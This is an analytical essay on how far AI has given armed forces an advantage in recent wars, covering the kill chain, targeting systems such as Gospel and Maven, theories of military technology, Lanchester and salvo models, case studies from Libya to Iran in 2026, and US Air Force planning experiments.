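# What recent wars show about AI as a source of military advantage

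## Military advantage and the places where AI enters a war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence for targets, steer drones and merge reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. The wars of the 2020s, above all those in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, are the first in which they have used it daily and on a large scale. These wars are therefore the best evidence of how much AI helps the side that has it, and for how long. That evidence matters to defence ministries deciding what to buy, and it bears on forecasts that some future AI system could give one state a lead that no rival could overcome.

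AI here means software that has learned from examples to recognise, predict or generate something, rather than software that follows rules its programmers wrote.

### Four kinds of advantage

Military planners divide war into three levels. In *AFDP 1*, the U.S. Air Force's basic doctrine, the strategic level covers why a war is fought and with what. The operational level covers which actions forces take, in what order and for how long, and the tactical level covers how they achieve the intended effects. Military advantage has the same three levels. A tactical advantage is an edge in single engagements, such as having drones that hit their targets more often than the enemy's. An operational advantage is an edge in a campaign, and a strategic advantage is an edge in achieving the war's political aims.

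Decisive advantage is rarer. It is a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals who cannot catch up or hit back in time. Even a huge lead is not decisive if rivals can copy or sidestep it within a few months.

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows that a military can have an advantage at some of these levels without having it at others. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff announced strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 6 April, CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, put the total above 13,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which takes its title from the American name for the campaign. American aircraft had air supremacy, meaning that Iran could do almost nothing to stop them, and tactical and operational advantages are rarely larger than that.

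The political aims fared much worse. By early August, when Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* assessed the air campaign, five months of air supremacy had caused wide destruction but had not made Iran comply. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, was by most accounts at least as hardline. No inspector had verified where much of Iran's enriched uranium was. The Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane out of the Persian Gulf, was open when the war began but had since closed.

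More hits did not help because Iran needs only a credible threat to shipping to keep tankers out of the strait, and mines, small craft and missiles fired from the shore provide one cheaply. Destroying most of them leaves shipowners nearly as frightened as before. A 60-day memorandum between the two governments ran out on 17 August, as Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reported, and nothing permanent replaced it. The situation has since shifted somewhat in Washington's favour. By the American military's count, more than 4,000 commercial vessels have been guided out through the strait in recent months, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, updated on 4 December. But tankers were still being attacked, and Iran was calling its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

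Bad strategy, rather than technology, may explain how the war went. *Strategic Attack on Iran* largely supports that reading, since Washington's stated aims kept changing and no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the shock of the first nights. This is also a reason to assess the software separately from the war. Software that finds targets faster can work perfectly in a war that goes badly, so the war's outcome is weak evidence about the software. People more often forget that a high target count is also weak evidence about how the war is going.

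### The kill chain

Militaries describe an attack as a sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most armed forces, and the Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower think tank, call this sequence the kill chain. The kill chain is older than today's AI, and *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater.

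The bomber needed about twelve minutes. The forty-eight or so minutes before that went to handling the report and deciding what to do about it, which is the work AI is meant to speed up. Saddam Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. A faster process might have killed him if he had been in the building and left before the strike, but if the report was wrong, it would only have led to the same building being bombed sooner.

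Each step offers AI a different job. The definitions below follow *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

Finding means identifying an enemy object through intelligence and reconnaissance. Cameras and antennas collect far more than analysts can look at, so the work is mostly sorting. Image-recognition software scans satellite pictures and drone video for shapes it has been trained to recognize, such as a tank or a missile launcher, and passes the few promising frames to a person. Language software does the same for intercepted conversations. A signal classifier uses the frequency, timing and form of a radio transmission to estimate which type of radar, radio or drone sent it, which helps an electronic warfare crew decide what to jam.

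Fixing an object means establishing its exact coordinates and confirming what it is. Intelligence fusion, the combining of many sensors and sources into one picture, matters most at this step. A vehicle-shaped blur in a photograph and a burst of radio traffic are each weak evidence alone, but they are much stronger together if they come from the same clearing at the same hour. The American platform for this is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. Tracking means continuing to watch the object as it moves, and software can follow it from one video frame to the next.

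Despite its name, the fourth step, target, is about choosing the means of attack. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists several AI tasks that belong here, including ranking courses of action, matching weapons to targets and estimating harm to bystanders. Target recommendation systems, which propose people or places to strike, subject to human approval, span the first four steps. Israel's Gospel is the best-known example. According to *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it draws on phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensors to propose buildings to strike. Analysts then review the proposals and send the approved ones to the forces. A second Israeli system, Lavender, proposes people.

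In the engagement step, when the weapon is used, AI serves mainly as terminal guidance. An operator picks the target through the drone's camera, and onboard software keeps the drone on it for the last part of the flight, when jamming is likely to cut the radio link. In the last step, assessment, software can compare images from before and after a strike, but it is limited to what a camera can see, and a picture of a collapsed roof does not show what was underneath.

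The CSIS chapter reports that Ukrainian drone units using AI have sometimes cut the time from detection to destruction to just over 30 seconds. That is far less than the hour in Baghdad, but the two cases are hardly alike. A crew that spots a truck and already has an attack drone in the air doesn't need to divert a bomber or consult a distant headquarters. Much of the time saved probably comes from giving one crew both the sensor and the weapon.

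Speeding up one step also causes work to pile up at the next. According to the same chapter, Israeli officers used to identify about 50 targets a year by hand, while Gospel can generate more than 100 a day. People then have to check 100 targets a day or stop checking them properly.

A good deal of military AI is used outside the kill chain. The RUSI commentary mentions supply, maintenance schedules, training scenarios, translation and the defence of computer networks, and reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 uses. According to CSIS, Ukraine has used facial recognition to identify over a quarter of a million Russian soldiers. Such uses may well matter over a long war, but they barely appear in the figures that warring parties publish, so the evidence is mostly about strikes.

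### What often passes for AI

Most of the drones in these wars are not AI weapons. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its onboard camera, usually into a target that the pilot has identified. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, because the cables can't be jammed. These drones are, if anything, further from autonomy, since the cable is there to keep the pilot connected.

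Satellite links, satellite navigation and the jamming of either are radio engineering. Ukrainian jammers can push a Russian glide bomb up to a kilometre off course without either side using a learned model. In May 2025 Ukrainian sea drones shot down two Russian fighter jets with missiles guided by infrared seekers, a technology from the 1950s. Ordinary software also gets counted as AI. Pillar of Fire, the app that sends approved targets to Israeli units, is a delivery system, though it may be important to the speed of the whole process.

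Military AI includes more than chatbots. The Pentagon made commercial language models available to its three million personnel in December 2025, but Breaking Defense (2025) points out that many military tools, including those that recognise tanks, rely on other kinds of machine learning. A terminal guidance module, for example, is a small vision model on a cheap chip. It has little in common with a language model that summarises intelligence reports, so we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

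Some loitering munitions, weapons that circle an area until a target appears, are borderline cases. They home in on radar emissions without any learned model, but they choose a target in a sense, and people have called them autonomous for decades. A useful test is whether a weapon would perform much as before if its learned component failed. If it would, its success comes from something other than that component.

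### The wars that supply the evidence

Arguments about AI and military advantage rely mostly on eight conflicts, which vary widely in their value as evidence. In Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the new element was the drone, and almost all of the drones had human pilots. These wars are useful as a check on earlier claims that a new technology had transformed war. The fighting between India and Pakistan and the June 2025 war with Iran were short, and most of what is known about AI in them comes from officials on one side.

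The war in Ukraine has produced the longest record of data, and it is still changing. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compared maps from May and November and found that the front line had changed little, and that Russia lost more ground than it gained in September and October. *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (Meduza, 2026) described a months-long Ukrainian offensive that had pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres, while Russian troops pressed towards the town of Dobropillia.

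| War | Who fought | Documented AI uses | How matters stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019–20 | The Tripoli government, with Turkish help, against Khalifa Haftar's forces | UN experts described a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, able to attack without a data link; whether one did so is unproven | Ceasefire in October 2020, then rival governments |
| Syria, 2011–24 | The Assad government, Russia and Iran against rebels, some with Turkish support; the US against Islamic State | Little in Turkey's drone campaign of 2020; American image recognition helped find strike targets in February 2024 | Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 |
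| Nagorno-Karabakh, autumn 2020 | Azerbaijan against Armenian forces | Little; remotely piloted drones and loitering munitions | Azerbaijan won, and took the rest of the region in 2023 |
| Ukraine, since February 2022 | Russia against Ukraine | Terminal guidance, image recognition, target lists, facial recognition | Heavy fighting; talks deadlocked in November 2026 |
| Gaza, since October 2023 | Israel against Hamas | Gospel, Lavender, facial recognition at checkpoints | Ceasefire agreed in October 2025 |
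| India–Pakistan, May 2025 | India against Pakistan, four days | Indian officials credited AI tools with combining sensor data | Ceasefire on 10 May 2025 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then also the US, against Iran | Israeli officials described AI sifting intelligence for targets | Ceasefire after 12 days; war again in 2026 |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | The US and Israel against Iran | Maven Smart System, with a language model inside it | No settlement; US blockade, Hormuz contested |

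### Who supplies the numbers

Most figures on these wars come from the governments fighting them or the companies selling to them. CENTCOM's figure of 13,000 is the number of targets struck, and does not show how many were destroyed or how many mattered. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) went much further that April, declaring that Iran could no longer make ballistic missiles or long-range drones and that more than 2,000 strikes had shattered its command structures. In the week before 4 December, American forces were still destroying Iranian mine-laying drones in the strait. Both accounts can be true, but someone who had read only the April claims would not have expected such fighting to continue into the autumn.

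Iran's figures are no better. It has claimed daily that ships are hitting mines in the strait, while the US military insists there are none. CBS found that independent monitors had trouble confirming either claim. Meduza observed that in the Ukraine war, both governments are trying to persuade Washington that they are winning, which gives each a motive to skew its numbers while talks go on.

Vendors have a financial interest in optimism about military AI. Palantir's Maven contract had reached roughly $1.3 billion by May 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Corsight, the Israeli firm whose facial recognition the army used in Gaza, says its product can identify a face that is half hidden, but Israeli officers told the New York Times that it struggled with partly covered faces and grainy drone footage. Some military publications treat such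 claims with caution. A handbook from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, urges commanders to keep their expectations of AI products realistic and to discount the marketing. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, examines Israel's targeting tools at all six steps of the kill chain and refers to their "claimed effectiveness".

Even with honest figures, AI's effect would be hard to isolate, because these armies adopted it along with much else. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. A sworn declaration is better evidence than a press release, but it is unclear from "used AI" which steps AI sped up and how many targets the same force would have hit without it. Former commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose, a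 US military news site, thought AI's main contribution was faster analysis of when and where to strike.

A comparison over a longer period doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Coalition aircraft struck a little over 150 targets on the master attack plan in the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War, compared with more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran. But between the two wars, precision weapons went from a minority of the bombs dropped to the norm, stealth aircraft multiplied, and satellite guidance and long-range drones became routine. These changes could also explain some of the faster pace, so the RUSI commentary reasonably describes it as "seemingly enabled" by AI.

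Gaza has a different confounder, a change of policy. As Israel introduced target recommendation systems, it also became willing to strike junior members of Hamas. Either change alone would have lengthened the target list, so we can't tell from the total number of targets how much each contributed.

The clearest evidence of what AI guidance adds would come from flying the same drone against the same jamming, with the guidance on for some flights and off for others. Armies can run that comparison, and some probably have, but they have good reason to keep the results from the enemy. The results most likely to become public are the ones that help sell the drone.

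## Theories of military technology and their tests in earlier wars

Without public trials of that kind, arguments about what AI adds in war usually start from theories that scholars developed for older weapons such as machine guns, aircraft carriers and radar. Four theories have shaped the debate. They overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit, but they differ on who will gain most from AI.

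### What turns a technology into an advantage

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues that how an army fights, which he calls force employment, matters more than its equipment. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, trace his argument to the years before the First World War, when new guns made crossing open ground nearly suicidal. Soldiers survived by using cover, spreading out, pinning the enemy down with fire and moving in small independent units. They also learned to combine arms, so that infantry, tanks and artillery covered each other's weaknesses. Biddle calls these methods the modern system and argues that they protect troops even against twenty-first-century sensors.

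If he is right, software that spots tanks in drone video will be devastating against an army that parks its tanks in the open and much less useful against one that hides them. AI would then widen the gap between well-trained and badly trained armies more than the gap between rich and poor ones. But an army that scatters to survive struggles to gather enough troops to take ground, so sensors that force the enemy to scatter have some value even when they find no targets.

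Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, argues in his adoption capacity theory that an armed force's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money needed depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Organisational change is harder when an innovation upsets what a force sees as its main job or threatens the people at the top of it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. But because it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and transformed naval war.

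In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied this theory to AI, which he compares to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any weapon. He argues that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread fast and nobody will keep a lead for long. If the most useful military systems come out of defence laboratories, or need more computing power than most states can buy, the leaders will pull further ahead. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects military AI to spread fast in most areas. Both patterns could occur in the same war. A guidance module on a cheap chip is easy to copy, whereas a platform like Maven works only as well as the satellites and intelligence agencies that supply its data.

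Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay borrow their theory from economics. Machine learning makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using available data to fill in missing information. When one ingredient of a decision gets cheaper, the others become more valuable. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, lists the ingredients as data, prediction, judgment and action. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment with an umbrella. A model can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying one.

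The 2003 attempt to kill Saddam Hussein fits this scheme well. A model might have estimated the probability that he was in the building, but someone would still have had to decide what probability was high enough to justify bombing a neighbourhood.

Companies such as Amazon and FedEx profit from AI because they have clean data and a clear idea of what they want to predict. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, doubt that armies at war will often have either, and they expect armies that rely on AI to face uncertainty, friction inside their organisations and constant controversy. Enemies also have a strong incentive to corrupt the data. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgment as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. The theory dates from a time when AI mostly meant statistical prediction. Language models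 can now draft and rank courses of action, which looks much more like judgment. But a ranking depends on how much weight each aim gets, and it is still the commander's job to choose the weights.

Calcara and colleagues extend Biddle's argument to air warfare. They argue that guided missiles and better sensors have made the sky extremely dangerous for aircraft since about 1960. Israel, for example, lost fifty aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. Air forces and air defences must therefore each find the other without being found, a contest that Calcara and colleagues call the hider-finder competition.

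Air defences and the aircraft attacking them both have trouble hiding. A radar has to transmit to search, and its transmissions give away its position. An aircraft has no cover and stands out against an empty sky. To get through a modern air defence, an air force has to locate the radars, use decoys to get them switched on, jam or destroy them, and send strike aircraft through the gap before it closes. This takes expensive supporting equipment and practised crews, so on this theory drones mostly help the side that already has both.

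*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), by four of the same five researchers, disputes the common view that drones escape radar because they are small, slow and low. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of an object's radar reflection, so shrinking the reflection to a sixteenth only halves the range. Radar filters remove slow objects, but engineers can change the filters. Radars on masts, hills or aircraft can detect much of what flies low. The article also points out that forecasts of better drones tend to hold air defence constant, although machine learning improves radar processing too. However, the analysis covers only drones heavier than 600 kilograms, which excludes nearly all the drones at the front in Ukraine.

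### How much a better weapon is worth

None of these theories produces numerical estimates. Analysts who need numbers still use the differential equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed during the First World War to model combat.

Suppose that Blue has B soldiers and Red has R. Each Blue soldier disables b Red soldiers per hour, and each Red soldier disables r Blue soldiers per hour. Blue therefore loses r × R soldiers per hour, and Red loses b × B. These loss rates keep b × B² − r × R² constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers wins, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because extra soldiers add to their own side's fire and also spread the enemy's fire over more people.

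In the table below, Blue starts with 1,000 soldiers against Red's 2,000, and both sides fight to the end. Both sides start with an effectiveness of 1.

| Effectiveness | Blue's strength | Red's strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 1 × 1,000² = 1 million | 1 × 2,000² = 4 million | Red wins with about 1,730 left |
| 4 for Blue, 1 for Red | 4 million | 4 million | Both sides are wiped out |
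| 4 for both from the start | 4 million | 16 million | Red wins with about 1,730 left, in a quarter of the time |
| 4 for Blue alone until each side has lost half its soldiers, then 4 for both | 1 million at the switch | 4 million at the switch | Red wins with about 870 left |

A fourfold better weapon exactly offsets a twofold disadvantage in numbers, and the gain disappears once Red has the weapon too. The last row is closer to a long war, in which the enemy catches up partway through. Blue's temporary lead raises Red's losses from about 270 soldiers to about 1,130, but Red still wins.

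With a bigger lead, such as a weapon nine times as effective as Red's, Blue starts out stronger and wins if it keeps the lead. If it loses the lead, it still wins only if it already outnumbers Red. On these figures, the two sides are equal in number when each has about 790 soldiers left, and by then Red has lost 60% of its army. So we can predict little from the size of a lead unless we also know how fast the two sides are wearing each other down and how soon the weaker one can copy the weapon.

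The square law describes continuous fire, in which thousands of bullets or shells each do a little damage, as US Army special operations colonel Davis (2025) explains in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. Davis applies the law to both aimed and unaimed fire, but its usual textbook form requires aimed fire. When gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, they score more hits if the area is crowded, and fighting strength becomes effectiveness times numbers, rather than numbers squared. Quality then matters more, so four times the effectiveness would more than make up for half the numbers. The law also assumes that every soldier is visible and within range, which Biddle's modern system prevents.

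The law fails for missiles for different reasons. They arrive in bursts, a single missile can do great damage, and the defender can shoot them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, wrote separate equations for them. In their simplest form, the number of ships a fleet loses is the number of accurate missiles it fails to intercept, divided by the number of hits needed to disable one ship.

If four ships each fire six accurate missiles at a fleet of eight, and each of the eight can intercept two, eight missiles get through. If one hit disables a ship, the larger fleet is disabled before it has fired. If each ship could intercept three missiles, none would get through. Hughes set out to show that navies should build fewer, more capable ships, but his equations persuaded him of the opposite.

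Davis treats drones as salvo weapons and concludes that Hughes's and Lanchester's models apply in different places on the same battlefield. Far from the enemy, where drones can find and hit any large group, Hughes's equations favour dispersal. At the objective, once an attacker has suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, Lanchester's law still favours numbers. A force therefore has to scatter, gather quickly, and scatter again. Davis thinks this explains the war in Ukraine better than the old argument about whether attack or defence has the advantage.

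The salvo model implies that gains from AI will be uneven. Guidance software that raises the share of accurate drones helps little while the defender can still stop them all, but helps a great deal just past that point. Better interception can undo the gain just as abruptly.

Davis also compares costs. One Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 times the effect. This assumes that a drone hit is worth as much as a missile hit. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, finds instead that FPV drones usually disable large vehicles at best, leaving artillery or aircraft to finish them off.

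### Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Calcara and colleagues tested their theory on three wars that commentators had cited as proof of a drone revolution. In a revolution, drones should have got past air defences with few losses, helped weaker sides catch up, and made close combat unnecessary. If the hider-finder theory was right, their success should have depended on each side's defences, jamming and skill. The researchers used news reports and open-source analysis, which they checked against one another because all of it was partial.

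Libya is the clearest comparison, because the same drones did well or badly as the defences around them changed. Turkey gave the Tripoli government twelve Bayraktar TB2 drones between May and July 2019. The United Arab Emirates had given Khalifa Haftar's forces Russian-made Pantsir air defences, which cleared nearly all the drones from the sky within a few months. In November Turkey sent surface-to-air missiles and the KORAL jamming system. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones and KORAL jammed the Pantsirs' radars, so Tripoli's drones could operate again. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars, aimed with optical sensors instead, and began shooting down drones again, but too late to change the outcome.

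The Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones over the campaign but still won. Calcara and colleagues credit the victory to the Turkish intervention as a whole, which included Syrian mercenaries. Their arrival helped increase Tripoli's foreign contingent from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer.

In Syria, Russian defenders disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020, many of them crude ones that rebels had sent against Russia's air base at Khmeimim. Turkey did far better in the battle for Idlib in early 2020. Its forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed the air defences, and used drones to strike targets and pass coordinates to artillery. The Syrian army then banned phones and put its orders on paper, and the Turkish advantage dropped sharply. Intelligence fusion in general fails once the enemy stops producing the signals it relies on.

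Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest case for the theory. Azerbaijan flew some of the same types of drone that had fared badly in Libya and Syria, and in the opening days they destroyed around sixty Armenian air defence systems. Calcara and colleagues had said that systematic destruction of air defences would be evidence for a drone revolution. They attribute the losses to Armenia's weakness. Most of its missile batteries were Soviet models from the 1960s and 1970s, and its short-range systems sometimes detected drones but failed to intercept them.

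Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and sent them ahead as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track them, loitering munitions and anti-radiation missiles followed the signal back. Turkish jammers disrupted many of the remaining radars. Late in the war Armenia brought in newer Russian air-defense systems and began to shoot down more drones, but it had too few of these systems.

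Armenian ground troops made things worse by moving in large groups, in daylight and without air cover, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. Biddle's theory would predict heavy losses among troops this exposed. But the decisive battle was fought at close range. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines to Shusha, a hilltop town, and fought some 2,000 defenders street by street in fog that kept the drones out. Armenia gave in soon after the town fell.

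The three wars support the claim that drones depend on the systems and skill around them, but they are weaker evidence that drones made little difference. The paper that proposes this theory calls drones a significant force multiplier when an army combines them with other systems. Someone who thinks drones have revolutionised war could also answer that many countries' air defences look more like Armenia's than like Russia's. Skill is hard to measure before a war starts, so the theory is better at explaining results than at forecasting them. The wars are not direct evidence about AI, but they show that a new tool can look decisive for weeks because the other side has not yet adjusted.

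### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four-day war between India and Pakistan came three years after the hider-finder theory, so the theory could not have been shaped to fit it. Both countries also had modern air defences, unlike Armenia. But the two governments control most of the evidence.

Some facts are reasonably firm. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and a ceasefire took hold on 10 May. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, acknowledged on 31 May that India had lost some aircraft but did not say how many. Both sides used drones and loitering munitions. Satellite pictures showed damage at several Pakistani air bases after Indian missile strikes on the last day. Neither side launched a ground offensive.

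The rest of the evidence is mostly claims by the two governments. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets, and later six, which Chauhan denied. In August India's air force chief said India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft, and Pakistan denied losing any. India said Pakistan had sent over 300 to 400 drones in one night. Pakistan said it had brought down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops. Both governments had a domestic audience to reassure, so these totals deserve little weight.

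The firmly established facts of the war fit the theory fairly well. Drones did not let either side operate freely in the other's airspace, and missiles did the visible damage to air bases. Chauhan's account also fits. He said that India identified a tactical mistake behind its early losses, corrected it, and two days later flew its jets again to strike from long range. If so, a change in how the air force fought mattered more than any change in equipment. But Chauhan was explaining his own side's losses, so he had good reason to describe them as a mistake that was quickly fixed.

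The war cannot test the rest of the theory. Both sides had plenty of drones, so it does not show whether drones help the weaker side. There was also no ground offensive, so it provides no evidence about the future of close combat.

The AI tools that Indian officials praised would matter most for air defence, where Armenia had suffered badly because it failed to connect its sensors. But India had also connected its radars, guns and missiles through ordinary command networks, which could have produced much the same air picture without AI.

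### Revolution or evolution

The most serious challenge to this scepticism comes from Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, who argues that the war there is a revolution in military affairs. The idea came from Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s, who expected networks of sensors and precise weapons to transform conventional war, and Pentagon officials took it up. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) reserves the term for changes in which technology drives new ways of fighting, alters how states generate military power and forces lasting changes in how they organise their armies. His test is whether established doctrines stop working, so that forces that keep following them can no longer compete.

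He thinks several are failing. Western armies spent thirty years replacing quantity with a small number of precise, expensive weapons, but Ukraine now makes precise weapons by the million. NATO doctrine also treats control of the air as a single thing to be won. In Ukraine, control is split by altitude, and a force that controls the upper layer can still lose soldiers to drones flying at rooftop height. Likewise, American air supremacy in 2026 has not stopped Iran's drones. Delta, a Ukrainian system that merges reports from drones, sensors and soldiers, lets units see almost anything that moves in the open, so large formations come under fire before they can gather. Armies therefore depend on modifying their equipment quickly, and Ukrainian brigades run their own workshops to do it.

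AI has a small part in Zagorodnyuk's argument. He says that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often disappoint in battle, and that most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human. He expects autonomy to add to a transformation that is already under way without it.

Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay, two American military educators, wrote in 2025 that drones were revolutionary but have since changed their minds. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they compare drones with medieval cavalry. They argue that knights dominated because the Roman state that had trained and paid disciplined infantry was gone, and that knights lost once Swiss towns produced good infantry again, without any technological breakthrough. They argue that Russia's army left a similar gap when it failed to coordinate infantry, armour and aircraft on the road to Kyiv, settled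 into trenches, and gave drone pilots a mass of stationary targets. Against an army that could still manoeuvre, they write, drones would be "deadly nuisances".

The disagreement depends partly on whether the drones or the static front came first. The early events support Salinas and LeVay, because the drive on Kyiv collapsed in spring 2022, well before either side had FPV drones in large numbers. But they don't explain why the front stayed static. CNAS reported that by 2023 drones were making it hard for either side to mass troops, and Zagorodnyuk says this has since become much worse. Poor manoeuvre may have made the front static at first, giving drones an opportunity, and drones may then have kept it static.

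Zagorodnyuk also rejects the idea that drones work well only against weak armies, citing the trouble Iranian drones have given American and Gulf forces. But those drones were attacking bases and infrastructure, which can't move. Salinas and LeVay point out that no one has yet seen two large armies with drones fight before either has dug in, so their own claim about a well-trained army on the move is still an informed guess.

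In *What Military Revolution?*, the retired US Marine colonel Thomas Greenwood sets a stricter standard. He requires new technology, concepts and organisation to combine into a large gain over a particular enemy, and he finds no such gain in a war where neither side has broken through. He also doubts that military revolutions happen suddenly, citing laser-guided bombs. The United States used about as many of them over North Vietnam in late 1972 as in the 1991 Gulf War, but it took nearly two decades of improvement to make them so much more effective. Meanwhile, enemies copy what they can afford to copy and find countermeasures for the rest.

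Greenwood and Zagorodnyuk can both be right, because Zagorodnyuk measures how much a technology changes war and Greenwood measures whether it gives one side an advantage. Machine guns and barbed wire transformed war, but they produced a stalemate on the Western Front, where both sides had them. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. Zagorodnyuk's question is more urgent for someone planning an army, since an army that ignores drones will suffer badly whoever invented them. Greenwood's is the better guide to advantage, because a technology that reaches both sides at about the same time can transform a war without changing who is ahead.

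CNAS concluded in early 2024 that drones were an evolution in warfare, not a revolution, because human pilots flew most of them, they were small and poorly networked, and artillery did most of the damage. By 2026 the networks were much better, and Zagorodnyuk credits drone units with most of the casualties that Ukraine inflicts, but human pilots still do most of the flying. CNAS had allowed that drones might yet revolutionise war as they became better connected and more autonomous, and AI would have to supply the autonomy.

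## Experiments and exercises with military AI

Public trials that switch a drone's guidance on and off are hard to find, but the U.S. Air Force has published a similar comparison for air battle planners. The results come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams, most of them from private companies, build planning tools alongside military crews and then test the tools on simulated problems. The crews are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar planes or ground stations.

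### The DASH experiments

The Air Force divides battle management into separate decisions, and each of the first three DASH experiments dealt with one. DASH 1 dealt with deciding which actions toward an object, from attack to rescue, are possible, permitted and worth taking. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers first ran a combat scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline, then ran a similar scenario with the new software.

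DASH 2 dealt with choosing a weapon for a target already identified. DASH 3 added the support a mission needs, such as refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance, and brought in British operators. In May 2026 a larger experiment called MASH linked the three decisions, so that one company's tool passed its results to another's.

| Experiment | Decision | People without AI | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
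| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions to consider | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers, similar errors |
| DASH 2, August 2025 | Which weapon to use | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to carry out the whole mission | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% of plans valid for the best tool |
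| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one captain's account |

In every test the software was much faster. Crews in DASH 1 did their baseline run first, so practice may have helped them a little, but practice alone would not make them seven times faster in two weeks.

The AI's speed advantage in DASH 2 depends on whether the time includes checking the plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the times Major General Robert Claude gave reporters amount to a 400-fold difference, but they cover only writing the plans. If an officer needed a minute to check each AI plan, ten would take about ten minutes. People would need about 53 minutes to write ten, so the advantage would drop to about fivefold.

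The MASH figure, which covers a longer stretch of the work, is in that range. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* attributes it to Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager who was comparing his team's output with that of a week earlier. It is one officer's impression, and his team had also had a week to learn the problem. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, the director of the experiments, said the data analysis was still under way and early trends matched the previous results.

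Even MASH covered only part of the process of turning raw information into a plan that forces can carry out, which the Air Force's model divides into 13 steps. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the process by less than 8%.

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the DASH 2 software was about as accurate as people, but Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Both can be true, since people's plans contain mistakes too. The errors Claude described were subtle, such as picking the wrong sensor for the weather, and an officer needs expertise to catch them.

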